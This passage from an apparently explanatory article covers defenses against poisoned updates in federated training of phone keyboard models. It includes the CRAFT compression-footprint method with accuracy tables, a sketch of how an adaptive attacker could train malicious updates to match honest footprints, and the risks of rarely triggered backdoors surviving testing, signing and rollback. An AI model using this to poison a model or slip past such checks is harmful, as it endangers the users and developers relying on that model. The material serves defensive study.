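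Attestation also makes fake clients more expensive, because each one needs a real phone. To stop one phone from acting as many, the system has to limit how often each phone contributes. But the server deliberately keeps no identifier for returning phones, so the phone may have to do the counting. In one application Eichner and colleagues describe, software on the phone ensures that the phone uploads its data only once per period. A modified phone could ignore that rule, so the limit is only as reliable as the attestation. Strict checks would also exclude some honest people with old or modified phones.

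### Using compression to spot poisoned updates

Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, propose checking how each update responds to compression. They mean the compression that shortens uploads, not the quantization of the released model. Suppose a compressor rounds values to the nearest 0.1:

| | Update | After compression | Values that become 0 | Error relative to length |
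|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.02, −0.03, 0.31, 0.04 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0 | 3 | 17% |
| Malicious | 0.06, 0.07, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 49% |

CRAFT uses a more sophisticated compressor, SZ2. The server decompresses each update, puts all of them on a common scale and recompresses them itself, so clients can't falsify the result. It then records five numbers as each update's "footprint": the relative error, the mean squared error, the change in direction, the change in the share of near-zero values and how much the data shrank.

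Next, the server finds the smallest region centred on one client's footprint that contains a majority of clients. A client's weight depends on its distance from that centre, d, measured in units of the region's radius:

weight = 1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

The weight is 0.94 at a quarter of the radius and 0.06 at the edge of the region. Finally, the server takes a weighted median of the original decompressed updates.

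In the main tests, nine of 25 clients tried to lower the model's accuracy. The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four of the six attacks.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Reversed updates (IPM) | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 52.3% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 48.0% | 17.7% | 57.4% |
| DnC | 57.3% | 51.3% | 58.8% | 54.3% |
| CRAFT | 58.8% | 54.1% | 57.8% | 56.7% |

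In tests on three datasets with six attacks each, CRAFT was the best of seven methods in seven of the 18 combinations and within 1.7 points of the best in the other 11. DnC, which checks the updates for suspicious directions, did better than CRAFT in nine combinations and worse in the other nine. CRAFT's advantage over DnC is that it doesn't require the server to be given the number of attackers.

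The weighting seems badly suited to phones. It always places nearly half of the clients at or beyond the edge of the majority region, so they get a weight of 0.06 or less even if everyone is honest. That does little harm when all clients have similar data, as in the main tests, but on phones it could largely exclude people who type unusual things. When Shome and Eiers made the data uneven, attackers still got less than 2% of the total weight, but that test doesn't show how well the model worked for honest clients that got little weight.

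An attacker who knows about CRAFT could probably adapt to it. Shome and Eiers tested one such attacker, who sent reversed updates and chose the strength that did the most damage after CRAFT had assigned its weights. This made little difference on CIFAR-10 and did more damage on Fashion-MNIST, though the attackers' weight stayed below the 36% they would get under plain averaging. But this attacker changed only the strength of the update, not its shape. A stronger attacker could run the same compressor on a phone, measure the footprint of an honest update and train a malicious update to match it. The footprint is only five numbers, so matching it would still leave the attacker thousands or millions of parameters to work with. The attacker would have to estimate the other clients' values, which shouldn't be hard if their data is similar.

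CRAFT also requires access to every update, and Shome and Eiers did not test it against backdoors. As of 2026, it is an interesting extra signal for a server that already uses trusted hardware, but it cannot check updates hidden by secure aggregation.

### Testing, signing and withdrawing a release

The developer compresses the model for release after all these checks, and the rounding involved can activate behaviour that was absent on the server. The final test should therefore use the exact file that phones will receive, with the same adapter, vocabulary and input-processing code. Ideally, it should also run on the main types of phone chip, which may round intermediate values differently. Backdoor detectors have done poorly on quantized models, so the developer has to rely mainly on ordinary behavioural tests.

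Those tests can miss a backdoor whose trigger rarely appears in ordinary messages. If the trigger appears in one of every 10 million messages, a test with 100,000 messages has about a 1% chance of including it, but the attacker can send it to anyone at any time. Live trials can miss the backdoor too. Google's trial of its English keyboard model measured typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions, and a rarely triggered backdoor would barely affect either. Comparing the new file's answers with the previous release's can reveal unexpected changes, but only if the test includes inputs that trigger them.

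After testing, the developer signs the file. The signature is made from a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and the developer's secret key, and a phone can use it to verify who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. The developer should compress the model before testing it, then sign the same bytes that were tested. If a phone quantizes the model or merges an adapter after download, it runs a version that the signature doesn't cover.

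A valid signature doesn't show that everyone received the same file, because a dishonest insider could sign a special version for one person. For training, Ma and colleagues suggest that clients send a fingerprint of the model they received to a committee of other clients, which excludes any client whose fingerprint differs from the majority's. For releases, the developer could publish the fingerprint of every version in a public log, much as Google already does for the programs allowed to process people's uploads.

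Signed files also need version numbers. An old release with a known backdoor still has a valid signature, so phones should refuse to replace a newer model with an older one. To go back to an earlier model, the developer can sign the old weights again under a new version number. Going back stops the harm only on phones that install the replacement, and only after somebody has noticed the problem.

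The training run itself is harder to roll back. To protect privacy, Google's trusted-hardware system doesn't let a run restart from before its last published checkpoint. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program publishes a checkpoint every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It can resume from rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier. If the developer discovered that poisoned uploads had begun to affect the model around round 150, it could still release the checkpoint from round 140, but it couldn't continue the run from there. It could start again with the same data only if the phones' policies allowed another run and the decryption keys hadn't expired. It would also need an automatic way to exclude the poisoned uploads, because nobody at the company can read them.
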